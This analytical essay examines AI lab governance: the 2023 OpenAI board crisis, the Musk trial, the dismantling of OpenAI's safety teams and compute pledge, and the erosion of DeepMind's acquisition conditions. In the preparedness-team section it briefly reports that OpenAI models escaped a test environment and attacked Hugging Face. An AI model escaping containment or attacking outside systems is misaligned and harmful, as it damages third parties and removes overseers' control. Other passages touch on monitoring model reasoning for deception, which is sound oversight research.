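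The board is strongest if Microsoft has no license to OpenAI's technology and makes no job offer to its staff. OpenAI then keeps most of its staff, and Microsoft has to negotiate with the board. If Microsoft has only the license, it can wait out a long dispute, but it may lose the researchers to Google. If Microsoft makes only the job offer, it gets the researchers, but they can't lawfully bring OpenAI's code. They might need a year or more to rebuild what they had, and Microsoft would have little to sell in the meantime.

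In November 2023, Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI gave it, besides the license, the lab's "know-how" and the right to place 20 of its own full-time employees there, according to Piedmont Exedra's account of Nadella's testimony. Microsoft also owned the computers OpenAI ran on. Nadella had said in an interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Asked about this at the trial, he said he had been talking about the technology, and that if OpenAI imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear."

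The combination also undermined the board's most drastic option, which was to let the company be destroyed. At a meeting after the firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that this would happen if Altman didn't return, and that it would be inconsistent with the company's mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

Her answer has a serious argument behind it. The nonprofit existed to make AGI benefit humanity, and its directors might reasonably prefer no OpenAI to one they considered dangerous. But closing OpenAI would have served that purpose only if the work stopped or slowed. With the license and the job offer in place, the same people could have continued with much the same models at Microsoft, outside the board's control. Microsoft's directors answer to shareholders, and the company had never adopted OpenAI's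 Charter.

The comparison probably overstates Microsoft's strength slightly. Microsoft would have needed weeks to move hundreds of people, and many of them might have changed their minds once they saw a contract. If only 300 had left, the directors would have done better to wait. But they could not know how many would leave, and if nearly everyone had, the staff would have been very hard to replace.

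### Microsoft, money, loyalty and silence

During the crisis, Kahn (2023) argued in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* that Altman would probably owe any return to Nadella. The order of events partly supports this. On Sunday the directors felt able to refuse Altman and appoint Shear. They gave way after Microsoft made its public offer and the staff signed the letter.

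But the revolt began before Microsoft made any offer. Brockman, Pachocki and the other researchers resigned on Friday, and many more employees were already threatening to follow. Microsoft's offer gave them somewhere to go together, which made the threat much more believable. The published messages do not show Microsoft threatening to cut off OpenAI's computing. It may not have needed to, since the directors knew that Microsoft owned the machines OpenAI relied on.

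The employees' financial stake can explain why so many of them signed. Most people would object to a decision that put a large share sale at risk, whatever they thought of the chief executive. But alone it gave them a reason to complain rather than to resign, because anyone who left would normally forfeit their unvested shares. Microsoft's willingness to match those shares removed much of that cost, so staff could afford to carry out their threat to resign. The financial stake and Microsoft's offer are therefore hard to treat as rival explanations.

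At least some employees were loyal to Altman. Brockman and the researchers who left on Friday quit before they had another job offer. The letter is weaker evidence of loyalty, because signing it carried little risk, and refusing may have been uncomfortable once most colleagues had signed. An employee who disliked Altman but wanted to sell shares would also have had a reason to sign. Even Sutskever signed, though he had just called Altman a liar in a 52-page memo.

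He said he reversed his position to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and called the move "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. He also testified that he was not worried that weekend about losing his shares. This is his own account of his motives, and his stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. But it is consistent with his earlier vote to fire Altman, which put those shares at risk.

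The board made this worse by not explaining its decision. Nadella said he never learned what the phrase about candour referred to, even after talking to directors. Employees had no more information than he did, and they were hearing from Altman and Brockman, whom they knew well. Toner's remark about the mission, however defensible, could only have convinced the executives that the directors didn't mind losing the company. If the board had published three or four documented examples of Altman misleading it, some of the staff and perhaps Microsoft might have hesitated.

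The board would have had trouble explaining its decision. The evidence had come largely from Murati, who by Sunday wanted the decision undone, and nobody seems to have checked it with the other people it concerned. An explanation also might not have been enough. Sutskever knew the board's reasons better than anyone, because he had written most of them down, and he still changed his mind when he thought the company would collapse.

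The immediate reason the board reinstated Sam Altman was the threat of mass resignation, which Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made credible. The board's silence probably made the revolt larger and faster than necessary. The record doesn't clearly establish how much of the revolt came from loyalty to Altman and how much from money. The board might have succeeded if it had lined up a permanent successor, checked its evidence, briefed Microsoft in confidence, and told staff on the Friday it fired Altman that their planned share sale would go ahead. Even then, success would have depended on Microsoft not offering to hire the staff.

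### What the Musk trial left undecided

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping with the breach. His lawyers used the texts about board candidates to argue that Microsoft controlled the nonprofit in practice. After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury deliberated for two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

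The jurors ruled only on the questions about timing, not on the allegations, The Decoder reports. They accepted OpenAI's defence that any harm to Musk had happened before certain cut-off dates. The dates varied by claim, from August 2021 to August 2022, according to The American Bazaar, so all of them fell before the November 2023 crisis.

So the court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the nonprofit's mission, whether Microsoft had helped them, or whether Microsoft acted properly when it offered to hire OpenAI's staff and gave its opinions on new directors. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", and Musk said the only question was when the defendants had stolen a charity. The verdict supports neither claim. The testimony is still valuable because the witnesses gave it under oath and faced hostile questions, but nearly all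 of them had money or a reputation at stake.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact, and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026). In late May, Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). OpenAI was preparing counterclaims accusing Musk of abusing the legal process (*Jury Rules Against Elon Musk, Says His OpenAI Lawsuit Was Too Late*, 2026).

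### How far was safety at issue?

The testimony gives only limited support to some early commentary that described the firing as a board stopping a reckless chief executive for safety reasons. No director has said under oath that the board fired Altman to prevent the release of a particular model or because he had broken a particular safety rule.

Sutskever did raise safety in his memo, accusing Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". At the trial, he explained that if executives don't have correct information, the environment is not "conducive to reach any grand goal". This complaint about management would apply equally to a company that builds aircraft or runs hospitals.

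The part of the memo most closely linked to a specific commitment concerns the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft bypassed in India. Sutskever alleged that, in a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4, Altman had lied to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the safety board. If Altman had misrepresented a colleague's advice in order to avoid a safety review, the directors would have had a strong reason to act.

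But the evidence for this is thin. Sutskever got the story from Murati and never asked Kwon about it. He testified that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He also said he had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but had since realised he didn't.

Safety was at issue indirectly. Directors who don't work at a lab rely on its chief executive to tell them which models are about to launch and which tests have failed. If he misleads them, they can't enforce even good safety commitments. A board could reasonably dismiss a chief executive for that alone, before anything dangerous happened. This seems to be roughly what Toner meant by resistance to oversight, though the board never gave the staff or the public that explanation.

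Musk's lawyer asked Microsoft's Satya Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for OpenAI's board had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors with "the right sort of maturity" to keep it from collapsing. OpenAI has since added Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs its safety committee. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit company's.

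## What happens to safety promises when the people behind them leave?

Sutskever lost his seat on OpenAI's board when Altman returned in November 2023. He formally remained an employee until May 2024 but never went back to work. Before the crisis, he had co-led the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised this research a fifth of its computing power. People who knew the team's work say nobody else on it had enough influence to argue for that computing power.

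A safety commitment can depend on a few individuals. Suppose a lab's framework requires it to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A handful of biologists and engineers know how to run the test and recognise a worrying result. A manager decides how many chips they can use. Someone remembers why the lab skipped part of the test last time. If a model fails, someone senior enough for the chief executive to listen to has to say that the launch must wait. When one of these people leaves, the lab may stop following part of its framework, and outsiders may not notice for months.

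### What OpenAI promised the superalignment team

OpenAI announced the team in July 2023. It planned to build an AI that could do alignment research roughly as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for the problem. It called the team its main research bet, but expected many other teams to contribute.

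This wording leaves a lot open. The 20% was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it would buy later. It was also for the problem as a whole, so other teams' work could count. And OpenAI did not specify how much the researchers would get each year. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, that the company never explained this to them either. The source gave three possible readings. They are easier to compare if we count OpenAI's supply in July 2023 as 100 units of computing a year:

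| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz of the New Yorker, whom thezvi quotes, that it actually got between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the company's oldest machines, with the worst chips.

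That is well short of what the first two readings require. OpenAI would have been on schedule under the third when it closed the team in May 2024, but that reading is hard to believe. When the team's other leader, Jan Leike, complained to Murati about the shortage, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the computing in the fourth year, she could have told him so.

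The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI denies. The passage thezvi quotes includes no denial of the 1–2% figure, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions in 2024.

The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI has bought so much computing since 2023 that a fifth of its supply then must be a small part of what it has now. It could therefore still keep the literal promise, or may already have done so through other teams, but the researchers who joined the team in 2023 expected to use the chips themselves. To check whether OpenAI has kept the promise, an outsider would need to know how much computing it had secured in July 2023 and how much it has used on this problem since.

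### How the team lost the argument over chips

The superalignment team's leaders had a public promise, but they did not control OpenAI's computing budget, which the company set every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra machines between budgets, but Kahn's sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions.

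Five of the sources said the chip shortage got worse after the November 2023 crisis, when the team lost Sutskever. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If so, his absence can't be the main cause, though it probably removed the team's best chance of fixing the problem.

None of these accounts describes an investor asking OpenAI to withhold the chips. But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers, and in early 2023 there weren't enough to serve everyone who wanted to use ChatGPT. Chips that the superalignment team used weren't available to serve paying customers.

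Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If he's right, the promise kept some worried researchers at OpenAI longer than they would otherwise have stayed. He resigned within days of Sutskever in May 2024, writing that he and OpenAI's leaders had disagreed about its core priorities until they "reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). He also complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was closing the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

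### The agreements that kept former staff quiet

Kahn's sources would not give their names because some feared for their jobs and some feared losing their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement not to criticise the company or acknowledge that this term existed, and told them they would forfeit their vested equity if they refused. If they signed and later broke the agreement, OpenAI could take the equity back.

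People who have just left a lab are often best placed to tell the public that it has broken a promise, because they know what happened and no longer need the salary. OpenAI's agreements gave departing employees a large financial reason to say nothing. The agreements also make polite farewells hard to interpret. When Sutskever left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He may have meant it, but six months earlier he had accused its chief executive of a pattern of lying.

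The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was changing its exit paperwork, and he invited worried former employees to contact him. Within days, and without a court order, OpenAI wrote to former employees to release most of them from the promise not to criticise it and to confirm that it would not cancel their vested equity.

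Current staff still have jobs to lose. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three replied that they had acted within the company's working norms at the time. They denied being the source of a press leak and warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

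The three have an obvious interest in promoting their own version of events, and OpenAI may have had good reasons. But the effect they describe doesn't depend on who is right. If employees can't tell which contacts with outsiders are allowed, the cautious ones will stop making them.

### Which duties moved, and which ended

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since 2024:

| Team | Its work | What happened |
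|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI smarter than people | Closed May 2024; about 25 staff moved to other teams |
| AGI readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Closed October 2024; other teams absorbed it |
| Mission alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity | Closed early 2026; seven staff moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | Split by subject, July 2026; OpenAI denies closing it |

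OpenAI continued to do alignment research after it closed the superalignment team, but that work no longer had a separate group with its own claim on the company's chips. Altman and Brockman also set out a different emphasis, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to control much more powerful ones. That change might have been sensible, but it moved effort away from the problem for which OpenAI had promised the 20%.

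The AGI readiness team's duty to judge whether OpenAI was ready for AGI is harder to reassign. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, which he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, reports that he gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI could move his colleagues to other teams, but the duty ended unless the company also asked somebody there to take it over.

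Joshua Achiam led the mission alignment team until OpenAI closed it and made him "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He left the company that summer.

The preparedness team matters most of the four to safety commitments because it did much of the testing that OpenAI's safety framework requires. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team, and OpenAI said several teams now shared the preparedness work. In February 2026 it hired a new head, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, but he had left the post by August.

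A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been "the only person in there with a safety-focused role who was empowered". Kahn's sources described Sutskever's position on the superalignment team similarly. Another former employee wrote, "I could never really tell what we had promised", and didn't know who was working on the promises or whether the company had kept them. If few people know what a company has promised, a new manager can break a promise without realising it.

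Scandinaro's departure led to a public dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that nobody disputes that separate senior staff are responsible for separate risks.

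The two sides partly disagree about the word "disbanded", but whether anyone still considers the risks together matters more. A model that is moderately good at both hacking and biology might be more dangerous than a specialist in either field would conclude alone. Jain could assess the combined risk, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July after the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Jain replaced him and reports to Glaese, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that the demands on safety were increasing because the company was training models much faster and "release cycles have come down greatly".

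A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can find faults early, when they are easier to fix. After OpenAI moved the superalignment staff into its wider research arm in 2024, Holmes suggested in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the change might help, but accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. The drawback is that the head of safety now reports to someone who also runs research. If Jain wants to delay a model, she may first have to persuade the person responsible for finishing it.

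OpenAI also has a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which decides what safeguards a model needs. Its leaders serve one-year terms so the work doesn't depend on a single person. Sandhini Agarwal led it in 2025 and left the company in July 2026. Rotation should make such a departure less damaging, provided the new leaders have enough authority to refuse a launch.

In April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework that dropped at least one earlier promise. The company had said it would test versions of its models specially trained to be better at risky subjects such as bioengineering. These tests help to show what a criminal could do with a stolen model and some extra training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was pleased to see an update but noticed the omission. Candela had worked closely on the new framework before he stepped down, so his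 departure doesn't explain the change.

### Where the people went

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 to found Anthropic. Dario had fallen out with Altman over the merge-and-assist clause and many other things. According to Dario's notes, Altman later summoned him and Daniela and told them he had heard they were plotting a coup. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior".

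John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work after Leike, joined Anthropic in August 2024, as Leike had in May. Six months later, Schulman moved to Murati's startup, Thinking Machines. Lilian Weng, formerly OpenAI's head of safety, also went there. Scandinaro left Anthropic for OpenAI.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that their business model would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. But the company still needed AI chips, which it rents from Google. In 2025 Google's parent, Alphabet, and the chipmaker Nvidia reportedly invested in it. Meta tried to buy it that year, and when Sutskever refused, Meta hired Gross instead.

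Meta also recruited a group of OpenAI researchers in mid-2025, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence lab. Most were known for making models more capable, not for safety work. But a lab needs experienced model builders to explain how a new system works, so losing them can make its safety tests worse.

### Is it better to stay or to leave?

One view is that departures weaken the lab left behind. The best evidence comes from a plan OpenAI dropped in its early years. Executives had discussed having national governments compete to fund the company, and one employee, Page Hedley, was appalled that this might mean selling the technology to Vladimir Putin. According to the New Yorker, the executives abandoned the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought the risk of losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk of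 a war between great powers. Brockman says the plan was never serious.

If Hedley is right, safety-minded employees have influence because they might leave, and they lose it once they do. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff also threatened to leave in November 2023, to bring Altman back. But staying doesn't guarantee that a lab will keep its promises. Leike stayed at OpenAI for ten months after the 20% pledge without getting the chips.

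The opposite view is that people who leave spread good practice or build a stricter competitor. The careers of the three researchers OpenAI fired fit the first part of that view. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked on alignment at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped to found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and all three worked on whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning.

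Labs also copy each other's policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework that December. Anthropic's founders may deserve some credit for this, though the UK government had also asked labs for such policies before its November summit.

Whether Anthropic has made OpenAI more cautious is much less clear. Anthropic was the stricter lab in the 2026 Pentagon dispute, but its strictness didn't stop the Pentagon from signing an agreement with OpenAI instead.

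Competition from Anthropic may also push OpenAI to move faster. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Brockman was rebuilding OpenAI's leadership to try to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. If the Amodeis had stayed, OpenAI would have had more safety-minded managers and one fewer serious rival, but it might have ignored those managers. The 2020 departure probably did more for safety practice across the industry than for safety at OpenAI, though we can't know what would have happened if they had stayed.

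### What staffing figures can show

Most of these stories are about well-known people at one company, and journalists report resignations more often than new hires. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, gave a broader estimate in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on long-term risks had left (Fortune, 2024). This is one critic's estimate, and it depends on whom he counted.

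According to Obsolete's reporting, when OpenAI's board set up its safety committee in May 2024, the members included Altman and five other senior employees. Eleven months later, only two of those five were still in the same or similar jobs.

Neither figure shows whether safety staff leave faster than their colleagues. Suppose a lab employs 50 safety researchers and 950 other people, and 10 of the researchers leave in a year. If 190 of the others also leave, both groups have lost 20%, and the lab may simply be a hard place to work or one that other companies often recruit from. If it also hires 30 new safety researchers, it ends the year with 70, though it may have lost the 10 who knew the most. Even a senior departure isn't always a loss. Axios quotes a source who called the wider departures of OpenAI executives in 2026 a long-overdue clearing out of underperformers.

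Headcounts also can't establish how many employees would object to a dangerous launch. By October 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so concern about the speed of AI development evidently extended beyond the safety teams. To find out whether departures had weakened a particular commitment, an outsider would need the lab's records from before and after, showing which tests it ran, how much time it allowed for each, and how often someone stopped a launch.

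## What became of the conditions DeepMind set when Google bought it?

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014, it promised the lab's founders that it would set up an ethics board and would not put DeepMind's technology to military use. Neither promise has survived in its original form. Google has owned DeepMind for more than twelve years, so the lab has the longest record of what happens to such promises when the investor owns the whole lab.

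### What Google agreed to

Google paid about $500 million for DeepMind, and the deal reportedly depended on Google creating an ethics board, according to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*. Facebook had apparently wanted DeepMind too, which gave the founders some bargaining power. A press report from the time, quoted in the forum thread *has someone had a polite word with them*, said DeepMind had pushed for the board, which was to devise rules for how Google could use the technology.

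Outsiders learned little else about the ethics board. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, wondered whether DeepMind wanted the board as a basic precaution or as a last-ditch attempt to save humanity from extinction. In 2019 The Economist reported that the board would own any AGI DeepMind built, a much larger power than writing rules. This resembles OpenAI's AGI clause but goes further, since Google would have owned the lab but not its most important product. The Verge, recalling the report in 2021, noted that the board's scope and membership had always been unclear.

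The evidence for the military limit is better, though the contract is not public. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who ran DeepMind until 2026, has said the acquisition agreement barred Google from using any technology "coming out of DeepMind" for military or intelligence purposes. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who left the lab in June 2026, quotes him in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* calls the limit a pledge that Hassabis extracted from Google. When TIME's interviewer told him it was part of a contract he had signed, Hassabis did not dispute this and defended the later change.

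The military limit was probably a term of the contract. It was broad, covering a model that plans supply routes as well as one that picks targets. But once the sale closed, Google owned the company it had made the promise to. The founders may have kept a personal right to sue, but they would have had to sue their own employer.

### The ethics board and the attempt to leave

In a separate promise, DeepMind repeatedly said it would never share patient data from its app Streams with Google. The app used the data to help doctors and nurses in several British public hospitals. In 2018 the founders announced that Google would take control of Streams. MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* judged that DeepMind seemed to be weakening its commitment. The transfer didn't prove that Google would misuse the records, but the promise had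 relied on a separation between the two companies that Google could remove by reorganising its own business.

DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to make the separation legally binding. They proposed a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). The Verge reported that the founders believed no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

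As DeepMind's owner, Google could decide who used an AGI and what for, whatever the researchers thought. In a nonprofit structure, directors would have had a duty to a stated purpose, and no shareholder could have claimed the technology. But Google was covering DeepMind's large losses, so the founders were asking it to keep funding the lab while giving up control of the technology that might eventually repay it. They also had less leverage than in 2014, because they no longer owned the company and could not offer it to Facebook.

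Google ended the talks in April 2021. DeepMind's future work would come under the Advanced Technology Review Council, staffed mostly by senior Google executives. According to The Verge, the Journal's report did not mention what had happened to the original ethics board. The new council might have been better able to stop a product because its members ran much of the company, but they also worked for the company that wanted to sell it. Nobody has suggested that the council would own an AGI.

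Hassabis later told his biographer that he had wanted a "trustless" arrangement that would protect safety without relying on anybody's good faith. He came to think this was unrealistic. He said that a governance board would probably make the wrong choice "when it came to the crunch", and that people who set firm limits years ahead would probably set them in the wrong places. He decided to earn Google's trust instead, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety question came up.

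Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, replies that an executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board, but with shares and friendships at stake and less transparency. He also points out that Hassabis adopted his philosophy of personal influence only after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had refused him a more independent structure. OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 supports Hassabis's doubts about boards, but it doesn't show that personal influence works any better.

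### How the military limit shrank

In 2018 Google's employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided to withdraw. It then published AI Principles, including a list of applications it would not pursue. DeepMind and its founders also signed a public pledge that year to take no part in lethal autonomous weapons. Google has since replaced its list with a more general test, and in 2026 it accepted even looser terms from the Pentagon.

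| Year | Limit | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology | Google and the other parties to the sale |
| 2018, AI Principles | No weapons mainly meant to injure people, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Google |
| 2018, public pledge | No part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons | Each signatory, for itself |
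| 2025, revised principles | Benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm | Google |
| 2026, Pentagon contract | AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google and the Pentagon |

The 2018 principles were narrower than the 2014 term, because they allowed military work that involved neither weapons nor the kinds of surveillance they banned. Even so, Turner reports that they led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract that year.

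The 2014 term would have restricted much more of Google's business after 2023, when the company merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. Before the merger, Google could sell armies its own AI without including DeepMind's. The combined lab then built Gemini, Google's main AI product, which the original term would have kept from every army and intelligence agency. It isn't clear whether Google and the founders formally cancelled the term or just stopped applying it.

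In May 2024 nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking its leaders to end military contracts and create a body to prevent new ones, TIME reported that August. They were concerned about Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google sells cloud and AI services to Israel. Google said the contract wasn't aimed at weapons or intelligence work. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that under the contract Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading arms manufacturers.

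On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he gave two main reasons: capable models, including Chinese and open-source ones, were now widely available, and "Western democratic values are under threat", so Google had a duty to help where it was especially able to. He suggested it could help defend against cyber and biological attacks that use AI. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons and thought Google had the right committees and senior people to judge difficult cases.

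The wide availability of models does weaken the case for abstaining, because an army that can't buy Google's model can buy a similar one. But Hassabis's example doesn't explain why Google had to drop the bans. Google could have defended hospitals or power grids from attack under the 2018 principles, which ruled out only abusive surveillance and weapons mainly meant to injure people.

Hassabis later told TIME that "nothing's changed about our principles", since Google had always weighed benefits against harms. The 2018 principles did include such a test, but they also included the bans. Turner objects that a real principle rules something out in advance, so a company can't argue its way around it when the benefits look large. Turner has the better argument here, because although a company that weighs each case may well reach good decisions, its customers and employees can't tell in advance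 what it will refuse.

### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

Google still turned down some military work after it changed the principles. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. According to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes, Google withdrew after an internal ethics review, though its official reason was a lack of resources.

By then, Pentagon officials were pressing the labs to accept "all lawful" uses of their models, a demand that Anthropic refused. Turner tried to persuade Google to refuse too. He organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, which about 250 staff signed. He also helped recruit Dean and others to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that the brief added to some officials' worries about relying on Google, so the staff had at least some effect on the negotiations.

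Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal with contract limits and a review body and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never gave Turner an answer.

Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that on Monday 27 April Google signed an agreement covering classified work. According to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, the news broke hours after more than 560 employees published a letter of protest. Turner, who also signed the letter, says the signatories asked Pichai to refuse classified contracts.

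Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relays a report that the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" and that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The contract reportedly contains the wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Turner reads "should not" as non-binding. That seems right in practice, because even if a court treated the words as a duty, Google would have to find out what the military had done before it could enforce them.

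Google defended the deal as a responsible way to support national security. A spokesperson said the company was providing API access to commercial models on standard industry terms and still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner suspects that "API access" means servers inside a military network with no connection back to Google. He has not seen the installation, but classified systems normally require that kind of isolation. If he's right, Google's staff can't watch how anyone uses the model or read its written reasoning for signs of deception, a check that Google's own safety framework discusses.

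Google had reason to fear refusing, because the government had just punished Anthropic for doing so. Turner had warned managers that the company's many government contracts and its antitrust cases would make it give in. Google's ownership can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI has no parent company and had signed an agreement two months earlier. An independent DeepMind might have signed too, but it would have had fewer government contracts to protect, and the people deciding would have been those who had once made this limit a condition of selling their company.

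By October a number of employees had resigned or were preparing to, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). One was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids. Outside the lab, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software, also left and wrote that management had "lost its moral compass". These numbers are small compared with the hundreds who signed letters, and Google has not changed the agreement.

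### What DeepMind got from Google

The founders sold DeepMind partly to get money and computers, and Google has supplied both. It covered the lab's losses for years before DeepMind had much to sell. TIME (2025) put the cost of creating AGI at hundreds of billions of dollars, which Google was "happily plowing" into the lab. During those years Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

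Safety research also continued. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, including Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Labs later used versions of this method to train chatbots. In 2025 DeepMind published a 145-page paper on its approach to making AGI safe. None of this shows whether safety researchers get enough of Google's chips, but they have not had to depend on a startup's next funding round.

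If DeepMind had stayed independent, it would probably have needed a cloud investor, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and might then have faced minimum payments, parity clauses and pressure to launch. By selling to Google, it avoided those contracts but had no other supplier or investor to turn to when the two disagreed.

### Which conditions lasted?

Google kept paying for research, kept the lab's base in London, and has let DeepMind run much of its own research. Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive in August 2026 to concentrate on science. Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that several engineers feared the firewall between the lab and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. In Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, another DeepMind leader, said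 the lab's mission hadn't changed and his main focus was delivering the plan for Gemini.

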